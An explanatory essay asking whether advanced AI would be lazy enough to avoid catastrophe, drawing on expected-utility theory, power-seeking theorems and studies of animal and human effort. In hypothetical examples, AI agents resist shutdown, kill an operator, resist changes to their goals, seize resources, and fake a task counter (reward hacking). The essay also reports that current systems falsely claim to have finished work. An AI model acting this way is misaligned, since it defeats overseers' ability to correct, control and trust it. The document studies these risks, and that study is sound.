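# Would advanced AI be lazy? Bounded effort, utility maximisation and the case for AI catastrophe

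## What would it mean for an AI to be lazy?

People who argue that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe often picture an AI that pursues some goal tirelessly. Even if the goal is harmless in itself, an AI that never has enough of what it is after will keep gathering resources and removing obstacles, and humans may be among those obstacles. In the best-known illustration, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible ends up turning everything within reach into paperclips, including its makers.

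One reply is that no intelligence we know of pursues its goals tirelessly. People settle for a good-enough flat or job, and most would rather not work harder than they must. If this habit comes with intelligence, or with having limited time and energy, an advanced AI might have it too. The idea that real decision-makers settle for less than the best goes back to the economist Herbert Simon in the 1940s and 1950s, but its use in arguments about the dangers of AI is more recent.

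Writers on AI use "lazy" to mean quite different things. In April 2026 Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a widely read blog, quoted the software engineer Bryan Cantrill's complaint that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, "inherently lack the virtue of laziness". Cantrill argued that because work takes them no effort, they pile up code that no human programmer would have had the patience to write. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that current systems stop working early and claim to have finished when they plainly have not. Both complaints can be true, because Cantrill meant that the models lack a dislike of work, and a system can cut corners without disliking anything.

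### Agents, utility and maximisers

An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. A person is an agent, and so is a rat looking for food or a program playing chess. A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Here, an agent "prefers" one outcome to another if it picks that outcome when it can have either, whether or not it has feelings. The numbers don't have to exist inside the agent, and an economist may use them simply to summarise its choices.

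Since actions seldom have certain results, an agent also needs some way of comparing gambles. The standard one is expected utility. Take each outcome that an action might have, multiply its utility by its probability, and add up the results:

EU(action) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

where x₁ to xₙ are the possible outcomes, p₁ to pₙ their probabilities if the agent takes the action, and u the utility function. The slogan of expected utility theory, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is "choose the act with the highest expected utility". A maximiser is an agent that always does so.

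Suppose an agent's utility is the number of paperclips it makes. It can bend wire by hand and be sure of making ten, or order a machine that has a 50% chance of making thirty and otherwise never arrives. Bending by hand has an expected utility of 10. Ordering the machine has an expected utility of ½ × 30 + ½ × 0 = 15, so a maximiser orders the machine.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* defines satisficing, Simon's term, as considering options until one meets a threshold fixed in advance, the "aspiration level", then taking it and looking no further. With a threshold of 10 in expected utility, both plans in the example pass, so a satisficer adopts whichever it considers first. This makes its behaviour harder to predict, because the threshold determines which options are acceptable but not which of them the agent will choose, and an enormous plan can be as acceptable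 as a modest one.

People on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk, also use a looser definition, in which a satisficer aims for a set level of utility instead of the maximum. This can blur the difference between a satisficer and a maximiser whose utility has a ceiling. Simon's satisficer stops once it meets its threshold. A maximiser whose utility rises with each paperclip up to ten and then stays flat also has no use for an eleventh, but it still compares every option, and if there is a one per cent chance that it has miscounted, it will prefer any action that shrinks that chance.

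Simon at first thought that people satisfice "because they have not the wits to maximize". He wanted economists to replace their ideal chooser, who knows every option and foresees every consequence, with one whose information and computing power match those of real organisms. Such a chooser is a bounded agent, meaning that its time, energy, memory and computation are all limited. In chess, one of Simon's examples, a player who tried to play perfectly by calculating every line would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Every physically possible agent is bounded in this sense, so calling an agent bounded tells us little unless we also know how tight its bounds are and what it does within them.

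The last term is effort cost: whatever an agent gives up, in energy, time, computation or comfort, by acting or thinking.

### Four kinds of laziness

Give four agents a coil of wire and the same request, ten paperclips.

An **effort-averse** agent counts work as a loss. Suppose a user wants ten paperclips. The agent gains 10 points for each one it makes, but loses 1 point for the effort of making the first, 3 for the second, 5 for the third and so on. It stops after the fifth, which takes 9 points of effort, because the sixth would take 11.

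A satisficer with a threshold of ten items makes ten and stops because ten is good enough, not to save effort. It would make ten thousand just as readily if that were the threshold.

The third agent has **limited computation**. It wants to find the best way of making paperclips, but it can compare only three ways of bending wire before its time runs out, and the best of the three wastes so much wire that the coil yields only eight paperclips. The agent is doing all it can, though an onlooker might call its work slack.

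The last agent **takes shortcuts**. The user checks the job by reading a counter, so the agent sets the counter to ten and makes nothing. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure of a task without achieving the task's purpose.

The four agents would behave differently if each had a machine that made a paperclip at the press of a button. The effort-averse agent would make more than ten, because only effort had held it back, and would keep going as long as it valued another paperclip more than it disliked pressing the button. The satisficer would press the button ten times. The agent with limited computation would have an easier way to make paperclips but no better judgement, so a faster processor would help it more. The shortcut-taker might well start making real paperclips, if pressing the button had become easier than tampering with the counter.

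If someone takes the machine away and locks up the remaining wire after each agent has made four paperclips, the effort-averse agent will probably stop, since another paperclip was barely worth the effort even before. The satisficer has not reached its threshold and is not averse to effort, so it will try to open the lock. Until it reaches that threshold, it can be as persistent as a maximiser.

The two kinds of laziness that people most often confuse restrain an agent in different ways. Effort aversion discourages actions that take a lot of effort, but not easy actions with large effects. Stopping at good enough limits how much the agent tries to achieve, but not what it will do to achieve it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, make a similar distinction in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*,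 a page of the book's online supplement. They separate an AI that hates work from one that does whatever gets the job done and then stops. They also note that lazy people are not necessarily easy to satisfy. Someone who professes no great ambitions may still agree to wipe out malaria if offered a reliable genie. They add that a more capable agent can get more done with the same effort, so a fixed dislike of effort rules out less as the agent's abilities grow.

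### The argument in steps

The steps below make the case for expecting an AI to be lazy and therefore harmless. Beside each step are the questions that test it.

| Step | Claim | Questions that test it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every intelligence we know of settles for good enough and avoids costly effort. | How lazy are animals and people, and why? |
| 2 | It does so because of intelligence itself, or because its resources are limited. | How lazy are animals and people, and why? Is laziness a failure to maximise, or maximising with effort counted as a cost? |
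| 3 | An advanced AI would share that cause. | Do current AI systems avoid effort? Would laziness persist as AI becomes more intelligent? |
| 4 | So an advanced AI would not act as a maximiser. | Do current AI systems pursue goals persistently and consistently? Would a lazy AI make itself, or build, something that is not lazy? |
| 5 | So catastrophe scenarios built on maximisers fail. | Why do arguments for AI catastrophe assume a maximiser? Would a lazy AI find taking over not worth the effort? |

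The argument depends on step 2 more than it seems to. The step attributes laziness to intelligence and limited resources, but these two causes support the rest of the argument very unequally. If intelligence itself made agents lazy, any sufficiently intelligent AI would be lazy whatever its hardware, but this conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If limited resources are the cause, an AI is lazy only to the extent that its resources are limited, and its owners can buy it more. Step 2 also omits a third possible cause. Animals had to find their own food, and those that wasted energy risked starving. Human laziness could have evolved under that pressure, in which case step 1 might be entirely true without being evidence about machines, which have never had to find food.

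The argument also has to use "lazy" in the same sense throughout, and it is easy to switch senses without noticing. The everyday observations behind step 1 mostly concern people who dislike effort or who stop at good enough. Evidence that computation has limits concerns a different sense of the word. Chess programs cannot calculate the game to its end, so by the strict definition none of them is a maximiser at chess, yet the best of them beat every human player. Limited computation makes an agent fall short of the best possible play, but it does not make the agent aim for less than a win.

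That leaves the move from step 4 to step 5. Agents that are not maximisers include one that stops after making ten paperclips and one that stops after converting half a continent into paperclips. Some of the reasoning behind the catastrophe scenarios may also apply to agents that are not strict maximisers. Instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and survival, could apply to a satisficer whose threshold is hard to reach. A defender of the argument therefore has to show that an advanced AI would be lazy enough, and in the right sense, to block the scenarios.

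### Three versions

Not every writer who connects laziness with safety accepts all five steps. *Laziness in AI*, a short LessWrong post by Richard Henage (2022), proposed laziness as a safeguard for designers to add. Henage reasoned that an AI with only human intelligence would seek power in pursuit of almost any goal, whereas ordinary people do not, so the difference must lie in motivation rather than intelligence. This amounts to rejecting half of step 2, because on Henage's view intelligence does not bring laziness with it, and designers have to create it by penalising the AI for hard work. Jon Garcia commented that limiting an AI's effort is not the same as limiting its impact on the world, though he thought the two were closely linked. He also distinguished the energy an AI would use to carry out a plan from the computation it would use to find one, and a designer could penalise either.

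Henage hopes to design laziness into AI, but titotal, a computational physicist who publishes under that name, expects it to emerge unintended. *How AI may become deceitful, sycophantic... and lazy* (titotal, 2025) argues that developers and customers reward systems for looking impressive at low cost, and so may end up with AI that cuts corners, flatters its users and lies about the quality of its work. Laziness here means taking shortcuts. titotal thinks such systems could do serious damage if governments or companies came to rely on them, but are unlikely to attempt anything as laborious as conquering the world.

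Francis Heylighen (2026) gives the most sweeping version of the argument in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, though he does not mention laziness. He holds that any realistic utility function is "physically uncomputable", because there are more possible courses of action than a computer could examine. He concludes that no AI, however intelligent, could maximise in the way the catastrophe scenarios require. If he is right, steps 1 to 3 are unnecessary, because we would not need evidence about animals or people to know that an impossible kind of agent will not be built. His case depends on the limits of computation, and on whether an agent that cannot find the best plan could still find one good enough to be dangerous.

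## Why do arguments for AI catastrophe assume a maximiser?

The maximiser came into arguments about AI risk largely through Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Omohundro, a computer scientist, claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives", tendencies they will show unless something counteracts them. He thought these drives would lead the systems to improve themselves until they behaved much like maximisers, even if nobody had set out to build one. Nick Bostrom built on this in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which contains the standard statements of the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. Later writers, including Yudkowsky and Soares, inherited the maximiser model. It is attractive partly because it makes an unfamiliar machine predictable, since anyone who knows a maximiser's goal can work out which actions serve it. It is also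 attractive because, if Omohundro was right, capable systems will come to fit the model whatever their designers intended.

### What follows from an open-ended goal

Omohundro's usual example is a robot whose utility is the number of chess games it wins against good players. The goal is open-ended because there is always another game to win. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro worked out what this robot would do if it were a maximiser.

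Suppose the roboticist tries to unplug the robot. An unplugged robot wins no games, so it has a reason to stop him, and to kill him if he seems likely to try again. Its utility function includes no penalty for murder. More computing power would help it find better moves, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it also has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. If someone wants to change its goal so that it plays draughts as well, it resists, because playing less chess is a worse result by its current goal.

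Omohundro also expected these systems to use every joule of energy to increase expected utility. A chess robot that sits motionless between games might therefore look lazy when it is only saving its battery.

None of this requires the robot to fear death or enjoy owning things, which is why Bostrom dislikes the word "drive". People file tax returns to avoid trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Bostrom also says an agent has this reason to survive only if its goal extends into the future and it could help achieve that goal by surviving. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy. An agent may also sometimes benefit from changing its own goals, for instance by coming to value keeping promises for its own sake so that others will trust it enough to make a deal.

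Bostrom's account of resources bears most directly on laziness. People often accumulate wealth to impress others, but Bostrom thinks a superintelligence with no neighbours to impress would still want more than a modest supply of computers. It could build and launch a single self-reproducing space probe, whose descendants would gather the resources of other star systems without further effort on its part. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use those resources to defend the planet or to calculate better ways of running it. Extra resources would be worth gathering even if they were of little value to it, because gathering them would take almost no effort.

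He applies the same reasoning to goals that look small. A maximiser whose goal is to make 32 paperclips can keep using resources to rule out a miscount, like the one whose utility stopped rising at ten. Suppose a correct batch is worth 100 points, there is a 1% chance of a mistake, and each check halves the chance that a mistake remains. The first check is then worth half a point, the second a quarter and the third an eighth. If checking subtracts nothing from its score, the agent never stops. If each check subtracts a tenth of a point for effort, it stops after three, and dividing that penalty by a thousand would add only ten more checks.

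Bostrom himself says that the pursuit is unlimited only if the agent gives up nothing that matters to it. So a slight aversion to effort can make a great difference when the goal is limited. It restrains the chess robot much less, because the thousandth win is worth as much to the robot as the first. If one win is worth the effort, so is the next, as long as the games don't get harder.

### The money pump

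Most AI systems have no utility function written into them. The usual reason given for expecting a capable one to be a maximiser is that a system that does not act like one will throw away things it values. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a conference talk transcript, Omohundro imagined someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Such a person would drive round in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off.

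An opponent could make money from such a circle, using what philosophers call a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A. It pays a dollar to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and another to swap B for A. It now has what it started with, less three dollars, and would make the same trades again.

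The next step in the argument is that capable agents will not tolerate such losses. Competitors have an incentive to find an agent's inconsistencies and profit from them, and natural selection works in a similar way. But Omohundro pointed out that both act only on weaknesses that somebody is already exploiting, whereas an AI that could inspect and rewrite itself could look for every weakness in advance. He concluded that once it had removed them all, it would behave as if it were maximising expected utility.

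For that last step he relied on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between gambles and makes four assumptions:

- **Completeness:** given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
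- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, and likewise for any other odds.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences meet these assumptions, each outcome can be given a number, called its utility, such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Only the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

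The theorem is not about trades or losses, and it does not show that intelligent agents meet the four assumptions. The coherence argument also needs the claims that agents violating these assumptions lose out and that capable agents will notice and correct themselves.

### Objections to the coherence argument

A money pump works only if someone exploits the agent's inconsistent preferences. Bostrom, discussing a similar argument about inconsistent probabilities, observes that an agent that expects to meet no clever bookmakers, or that refuses to bet, has little to lose by being inconsistent and may save itself some thinking. He adds that even intelligence may not be worth the resources it requires. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Omohundro also expected an AI to remove its irrationalities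 only if doing so did not take too many resources, so a bounded agent might leave many of them in place.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), is also sceptical of the argument, and cites Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales among its recent critics. Completeness is one weak point. Suppose an agent values both paperclips and staples but has no rate of exchange between them. It prefers neither a box of paperclips nor a box of staples, and adding a penny to the paperclips does not make it prefer them. This is not indifference, because an agent that valued the boxes exactly equally would prefer the one with the penny. No single utility function can represent such preferences. A trader might try to get the agent to swap the paperclips and penny for the staples, and then the staples for the paperclips alone, which would leave it a penny worse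 off. But the agent can avoid this money pump, without being an expected utility maximiser, by never accepting anything worse than what it has already given up.

Attempts at self-correction can also go wrong. Katja Grace, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. It notices an inconsistency in how it values oranges and pears, decides to value the two equally, and is as incoherent as before. Grace suspects that such failures are rarer than successful repairs. She argues that the coherence argument identifies a pressure on agents but doesn't establish how strong it is.

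Even if all of these objections fail, and every advanced AI does act as if it were maximising expected utility, it might still be lazy. A robot that lies on the floor all day is a perfect maximiser if we give a utility of 1 to the history in which it lies still at every moment, and 0 to every other history. Nobody can pump money out of it, because it never trades. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has made this objection, arguing that every behaviour maximises some utility function, so coherence alone cannot rule out laziness. To conclude that a coherent agent would rob banks, we must also assume that it cares about something in the world that extra resources would help it to get.

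Small differences in what a lazy agent cares about could matter a great deal. The robot just described would not get up even to stop someone unplugging it, because getting up would spoil its record. A robot that wanted to spend as many hours as possible at rest might get up, disable every off switch it could find, and then rest for a thousand years.

An agent's preferences might also depend on its circumstances, so that it wants paperclips in the factory and something different elsewhere. A single utility function can still describe such an agent if the description of each outcome includes the circumstances, but long-range predictions become much harder, because the agent may abandon in one setting a plan it began in another. Omohundro replies that if an agent foresees a change in its preferences and could prevent it, its present preferences give it a reason to do so. How far this applies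 to language models depends partly on how consistent their preferences are, which researchers can measure.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to turn the informal argument about resources and survival into mathematics. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) divide a model universe into regions. Their agent assigns a utility to the state of each region, has a stock of resources to use there, and always follows the best possible strategy. A "cheap lunch" is a course of action that returns the resources it uses and at some point yields more, as solar panels eventually generate more energy than was used to make them.

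Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in some region, which might be the one where humans live, and can get more resources out of it than it uses there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the extra resources would increase the agent's utility elsewhere, every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region. Even an agent that does care about the region will extract them if it can gain more utility elsewhere than it could possibly lose there.

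The proofs are simple, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say they will seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro convincing. The model also excludes laziness. A "cheap lunch" by definition returns at least the resources it uses, the agent has no aversion to effort beyond that use of resources, and it finds the best strategy without using any resources to search for it.

The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that we already knew an agent with no concern for humans would not treat them well. He gives the example of coffee beans, which he cares little for and grinds up every morning. How much the agent cares about the human region is an input to the model, and Thorstad expects human designers to set it high. The agent would then move resources towards humans instead of away from them. This reply assumes that designers can choose what an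 advanced AI cares about, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. They write in *Can we just make it lazy?*, another page of their book's supplement, that nobody knows how to give an AI any goal in a way that is likely to survive the step to superintelligence.

A better-known result, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, concerns agents that collect rewards as they move between states. As Thorstad explains it, they take an assignment of rewards to states and consider the other assignments produced by shuffling the same rewards among the states. In the situations the theorem covers, most of these assignments favour keeping options open. Since shutdown removes nearly all of an agent's options, many agents would have a reason to avoid it.

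Thorstad argues that this is still a long way from catastrophe. Power can be useful to many agents without their seeking it, and the argument for catastrophe requires them to seek so much that humanity permanently loses control. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He also objects that the theorems describe agents that are both very capable and very simple, so that an agent clever enough to overpower humanity cannot represent the reasons against doing so.

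Tarsney is more sympathetic, and his results clarify how much of the idea holds up. He assumes an expected utility maximiser but almost nothing about what it wants. Its utility function is random, in the sense that no outcome is more likely than any other to be the one it values. He measures power by the range of gambles over final outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one position offers everything that another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If the position extends the agent's range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept at least a small loss or risk to get there. Survival generally increases power by this measure, because an agent that survives can still do nothing and so get whatever would have happened without it.

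Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, and the results don't cover these choices. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof compares two kinds of power, a veto and a boost. If there are four possible outcomes, a veto lets the agent rule out one and makes the other three equally likely, while a boost raises the probability of one outcome to ½ and leaves the others at ⅙ each.

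| Agent | Expected utility with a veto | Expected utility with a boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | ⅚ |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | ⅓ | ½ |

The easily pleased agent prefers the veto and the other agent prefers the boost, so we cannot predict the choice without knowing something about what the agent wants. An agent that stops at good enough is much like the easily pleased one. It has little use for the power to bring about a perfect result, but it may want a lot of power to guard against a bad one.

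Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is a better guide to agents with a real chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would tempt most expected utility maximisers, unless their prospects were already very good or seeking it had serious drawbacks. A satisficer that can easily reach its threshold resembles the first exception, and an agent with a strong aversion to effort fits the second. Tarsney's results are therefore compatible with a lazy AI that does not seek power, but they give no reason to expect one.

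### Does the case need a strict maximiser?

Grace agrees with Heylighen that no physical system can be a strict maximiser, and she calls systems that push towards goals without being maximisers "pseudo-agents". Unlike him, she doesn't find this entirely reassuring. She describes a spectrum that starts with an ordinary thermostat and later includes one that also operates the windows. A system far along the spectrum pushes so hard to keep a room at 68 degrees that it buys research, influences the surrounding culture and builds a mining empire. She says humans may not be very far along the spectrum but are already enough like maximisers to be alarming.

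Most of the chess robot's reasoning would still hold if the robot were only a competent pseudo-agent. It could notice that it can't win games while unplugged even if it couldn't find the best plan. It would need a goal it has not yet secured, enough skill to see what would help, and no strong reason against using the means available. The argument in *But why would the AI kill us?*, a LessWrong post, likewise requires only that the AI's goals are unrelated to ours and that more resources would help it achieve them. The post adds that the AI might see humans as a threat, since people who have built one superintelligence could build another. At least one of the formal results on power-seeking extends to satisficers. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a lazy AI would be dangerous, because it might build a harder-working one.

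Without a strict maximiser, the argument loses much of its predictive power. A maximiser takes every opportunity that increases its expected utility, however strange. Grace points out that a system can tend to bring about some result in many situations without seizing every chance to do so. She imagines a house-tidying machine that follows a huge number of fixed rules, each matching a situation to a movement. It might keep a house tidy for years without looking for new ways to do it or trying to improve itself. An AI working to make Walmart profitable might forecast sales and plan strategy without ever considering using nanotechnology to manipulate customers' brains, because its designers did not build in that kind of behaviour.

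Grace doubts that the market would push AI all the way to maximising. Buyers want systems that can pursue an objective without a person working out each step, which is a reason to build goal-directed ones. But employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to those who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways, and they may want the same from machines. If maximisers tend to cause damage whenever their goals are slightly wrong, customers have a reason to buy something less extreme. That reason is weaker when the damage falls on other people, and Grace accepts that the market would probably produce more goal-directed systems than would be best for society. She thinks we need evidence, not just abstract argument, to determine how goal-directed AI will become and how goal-directed it would have to be to cause a disaster.

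## How lazy are animals and people, and why?

The argument that an advanced AI would be lazy starts from animals and people, the only intelligent agents anyone could study before AI. Both avoid a lot of effort, but mostly when trying harder would get them little that they want. They often work hard when they have more to gain or lose.

### Animals with time to spare

The zoologist Joan Herbers (1981), in *Time resources and laziness in animals*, reported that many animals are idle for a surprising share of the time they could spend on other things. *Life in the Slow Lane* (Sims, 1993), a magazine article based partly on an interview with Herbers, gives figures for several species. Shrews rest for 68% of the time and look for food for only about a fifth of it, despite their reputation for being always hungry and on the move. Lions are active for less than a quarter of the time, browsing moose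 for about 48%, and migrating caribou for about 80%.

"Inactive" in such figures means little more than "not moving". *The ecology of resting behaviour in terrestrial vertebrates*, by Fradin, Sih and colleagues, reports that many species are inactive for more than half of the 24-hour day. But this includes sleep, which observers can't reliably tell from quiet rest without recording brain activity. Some motionless animals are also busy. Sims gives the example of a desert scorpion that seems to be waiting for a meal but is using sensors in its feet to detect the footsteps of insects.

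Herbers tried to explain the idleness with a model animal that works like a thermostat, starting to look for food when it feels hungry and stopping when it is full. It doesn't try to make the best use of its time. For many combinations of activity level and food supply, such an animal spends less than half its time looking for food. It is lazy in the sense that it stops at good enough. The model shows that a very simple rule could produce a lot of idleness, but it doesn't show that real animals follow that rule.

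Predators seem to fill up easily. Jeschke (2007), in *When carnivores are “full and lazy”*, compared how much 16 species of birds and mammals killed with how much energy they needed. Averaged across species, they met their needs in 88% of recorded cases and killed over a tenth more than they needed in 61%. Wolves fell short in only one of 38 cases. Most animals take longer to digest a meal than to catch and eat it, so a predator surrounded by prey spends much of its day too full to gain anything by hunting.

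Biologists disagree about whether any of this should be called "laziness". Herbers reserved the word for idle time that serves no function, and the biologist Paul Sherman told Sims that no such time exists, because natural selection acts on resting animals as much as on active ones. A lion asleep in the shade by a waterhole is keeping cool and is well placed to catch a warthog. Herbers accepted this but insisted that some animals are relaxing because they prefer it to working. They could both be right, since lions may enjoy resting because those that rested at the right times left more cubs.

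### Idle ants

In most colonies of social insects, about half the workers or more are inactive at any one time. In 2015 Daniel Charbonneau and Anna Dornhaus, entomologists at the University of Arizona, found that some *Temnothorax rugatulus* ants are consistently idle. Charbonneau described laziness as "a behavior in itself", according to the trade magazine Lab Manager.

The usual explanation is that idle ants are a reserve that goes to work when the colony needs it. Charbonneau, Sasaki and Dornhaus tested this in *Who needs ‘lazy’ workers?* (2017). They collected 20 colonies, with about 1,300 workers in total, painted each ant with its own combination of colours, and used five-minute films to record what it was doing each second. On average, the ants were motionless for 61% of the time and spent only 17% of it on tasks such as foraging, grooming and looking after the young. The researchers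 then removed a fifth of the workers: the most active ants from five colonies, the most inactive from nine, and a random selection from six.

Researchers removed the busiest ants, which had been working 42% of the time, more than twice the average. Within a week, the colonies were about as active as before. Many of the new hard workers had previously been idle or had wandered around the nest with no obvious task. When the researchers removed the most inactive ants instead, no others took their place, and two weeks later the colonies were still less inactive than before. The colonies seem to have a mechanism for maintaining the amount of work but not the amount of idleness.

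The experiment used only five colonies, and a few idle ants also became busy after the other two kinds of removal. Earlier experiments on other species had found no such reserve. *Explaining workers’ inactivity in social colonies from first principles* adds that nobody seems to have measured how much a colony gains from a reserve. Idle ants may also store food for the others, save their strength to lay their own eggs, or be too young or frail to work well.

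Even so, watching only one of the idle ants would give a misleading idea of the colony, which had enough spare workers to lose its busiest fifth and recover in a week.

### People and the law of less work

In 1943 the American psychologist Clark Hull proposed a "law of less work". He thought that if an animal had received the same reward equally often for two courses of action, it would gradually learn to choose the one that took less work (quoted in David, Vassena and Bijleveld, *The Unpleasantness of Thinking*, 2024). The law applies only when the rewards are equal, so it doesn't show how much reward an animal would give up to avoid work.

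People follow something like Hull's law when they walk. In 2015 Jessica Selinger and colleagues put volunteers in robotic exoskeletons that changed which way of walking used the least energy. The volunteers kept walking, so they weren't idle, but they adjusted their gait to save energy even though the savings were small.

The demand selection task, which Wouter Kool and colleagues introduced in 2010, is a standard test of whether people avoid mental effort. *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance* describes one version. Participants repeatedly choose between two patterns on a screen, and each choice brings up a digit. Depending on the digit's colour, they judge either whether it is odd or even, or whether it is more or less than five. One pattern usually leads to the same question as before, while the other usually switches to the other question, which is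 harder. Nobody tells the participants about this difference, but they are free to choose one pattern more often if they come to prefer it.

In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, 811 people chose the easier option 65% of the time, when indifference would have given 50%. The preference can be much stronger. In *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice*, which used a different pair of tasks, participants chose the easier task 87% of the time on average, and 46 of the 50 chose it more often than the harder one.

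Some of these people may have been avoiding mistakes rather than effort. In the larger study, they answered correctly 95% of the time on the easier option and 93% on the harder one. *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* accounted for each person's skill, and participants in its first two experiments were fairly indifferent between the options, with some preferring the harder one. However, the two levels of difficulty were close together, so choosing the easier option may have saved little effort.

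Choosing the easier task doesn't prove that the harder one feels unpleasant. To test whether effort is unpleasant, David and colleagues combined 170 studies, in which 4,670 people from 29 countries did 358 different tasks. After each task, participants rated their effort and frustration on a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index. When the average effort for a task was one point higher, average frustration was 0.85 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.96). The researchers tested whether 15 features of the tasks and participants altered this link, including age, education and whether people received feedback. The only significant difference was that the link was weaker, though still clear, in studies from Asia.

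David and colleagues suggest that mental effort is "inherently aversive". *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?* (2026), a reply in the same journal, calls this premature. It argues that the question about effort measures how difficult a task was, not how intensively people were thinking, and that the tasks may not have included any thinking that people had chosen to do. David and colleagues acknowledge another problem. Participants usually received the same reward however demanding their task was, so those with harder tasks may have resented the bad deal rather than the effort.

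Effort and discomfort also do not always rise and fall together. *Mental effort and discomfort* measured both during a demanding memory task and found that ratings of effort tended to fall as the task went on, while ratings of discomfort rose. Ratings of discomfort, but not of effort, predicted whether people would be willing to do the task again.

People also stop saving effort when they have a good enough reason to work hard. *Affective Influences on the Intensity of Mental Effort* (Gendolla, 2025) describes a theory that people work harder as a task gets harder, provided that success is possible and worth the effort. In a test recounted by David and colleagues, Michael Richter and colleagues gave people a mental task at one of four levels of difficulty and measured effort by the response of the heart and blood vessels. Effort rose from the easy version to the moderate one to the hard one,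 but people given an impossible version held back. Someone who looks lazy may therefore have decided that a task is hopeless or not worth doing, and may start working hard if that changes.

### When animals and people choose effort

Some animals work for food that they could have without working, which psychologists call contrafreeloading. In a typical experiment, an animal can eat from a full dish or press a lever to get the same food, and it presses the lever for at least part of its meal. Glen Jensen reported this in rats in 1963, and other researchers have since seen it in many species. One explanation is that the animal is learning about a second source of food, which would be useful if the dish were ever empty. If so, Hull's law could still hold, because pressing the lever brings information as well as food. But an agent that valued information in this way might keep working even when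 it had plenty.

Animals can also learn to work harder. Robert Eisenberger's theory of learned industriousness holds that if effort repeatedly leads to a reward, effort becomes rewarding in itself. David and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment in which Eisenberger and his colleagues rewarded five rats for running back and forth along an alley five times, and another five rats for doing it once. The rats that had run further later put more effort into a different task, pressing a lever. The experiment was too small to prove much, but Eisenberger reviewed about a hundred studies in 1992, many of which had similar results, and more recent experiments have found similar effects in people.

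Rats can't report how effort feels, so these experiments may show only that the animals had learned that effort is rewarded. Either way, how hard an animal works depends partly on what it has been rewarded for. This is relevant to AI because developers train many AI systems by rewarding success at tasks.

People avoid effort but sometimes value it too, which Michael Inzlicht and colleagues called the "effort paradox" in 2018. For example, millions of people play chess, and people often value a thing more because they worked for it. David and colleagues think chess players put up with the effort to win and feel competent, but still find the effort itself unpleasant.

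That may be true, but it would be hard to show. If a player says they enjoy thinking hard, one can always attribute the enjoyment to something that accompanied it. David and colleagues themselves expect it to be difficult to distinguish effort that has become less unpleasant from a task that has become more rewarding. The distinction matters less for predicting behaviour, since a player who hates the effort but badly wants to win may still stay up all night studying openings.

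### Would a machine have the same reasons to save effort?

The most obvious reason for an animal to save effort is that food is scarce, at least some of the time. This could explain even Jeschke's well-fed predators, because the biologist E. O. Wilson argued that the way animals divide their time evolves to suit the hardest periods they face. A large gut takes a lot of energy to maintain, so an animal that has to survive hard winters may do better with a small one. In summer it fills that gut quickly and has time to spare.

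Machines need energy too, and a robot that runs on a battery has a reason to conserve it. But an AI in a data centre doesn't run short of energy by working harder, because its owners pay for the electricity. It will conserve electricity only if its design or training gives it a reason to. It also has no equivalent of having eaten enough, unless its goal has a limit.

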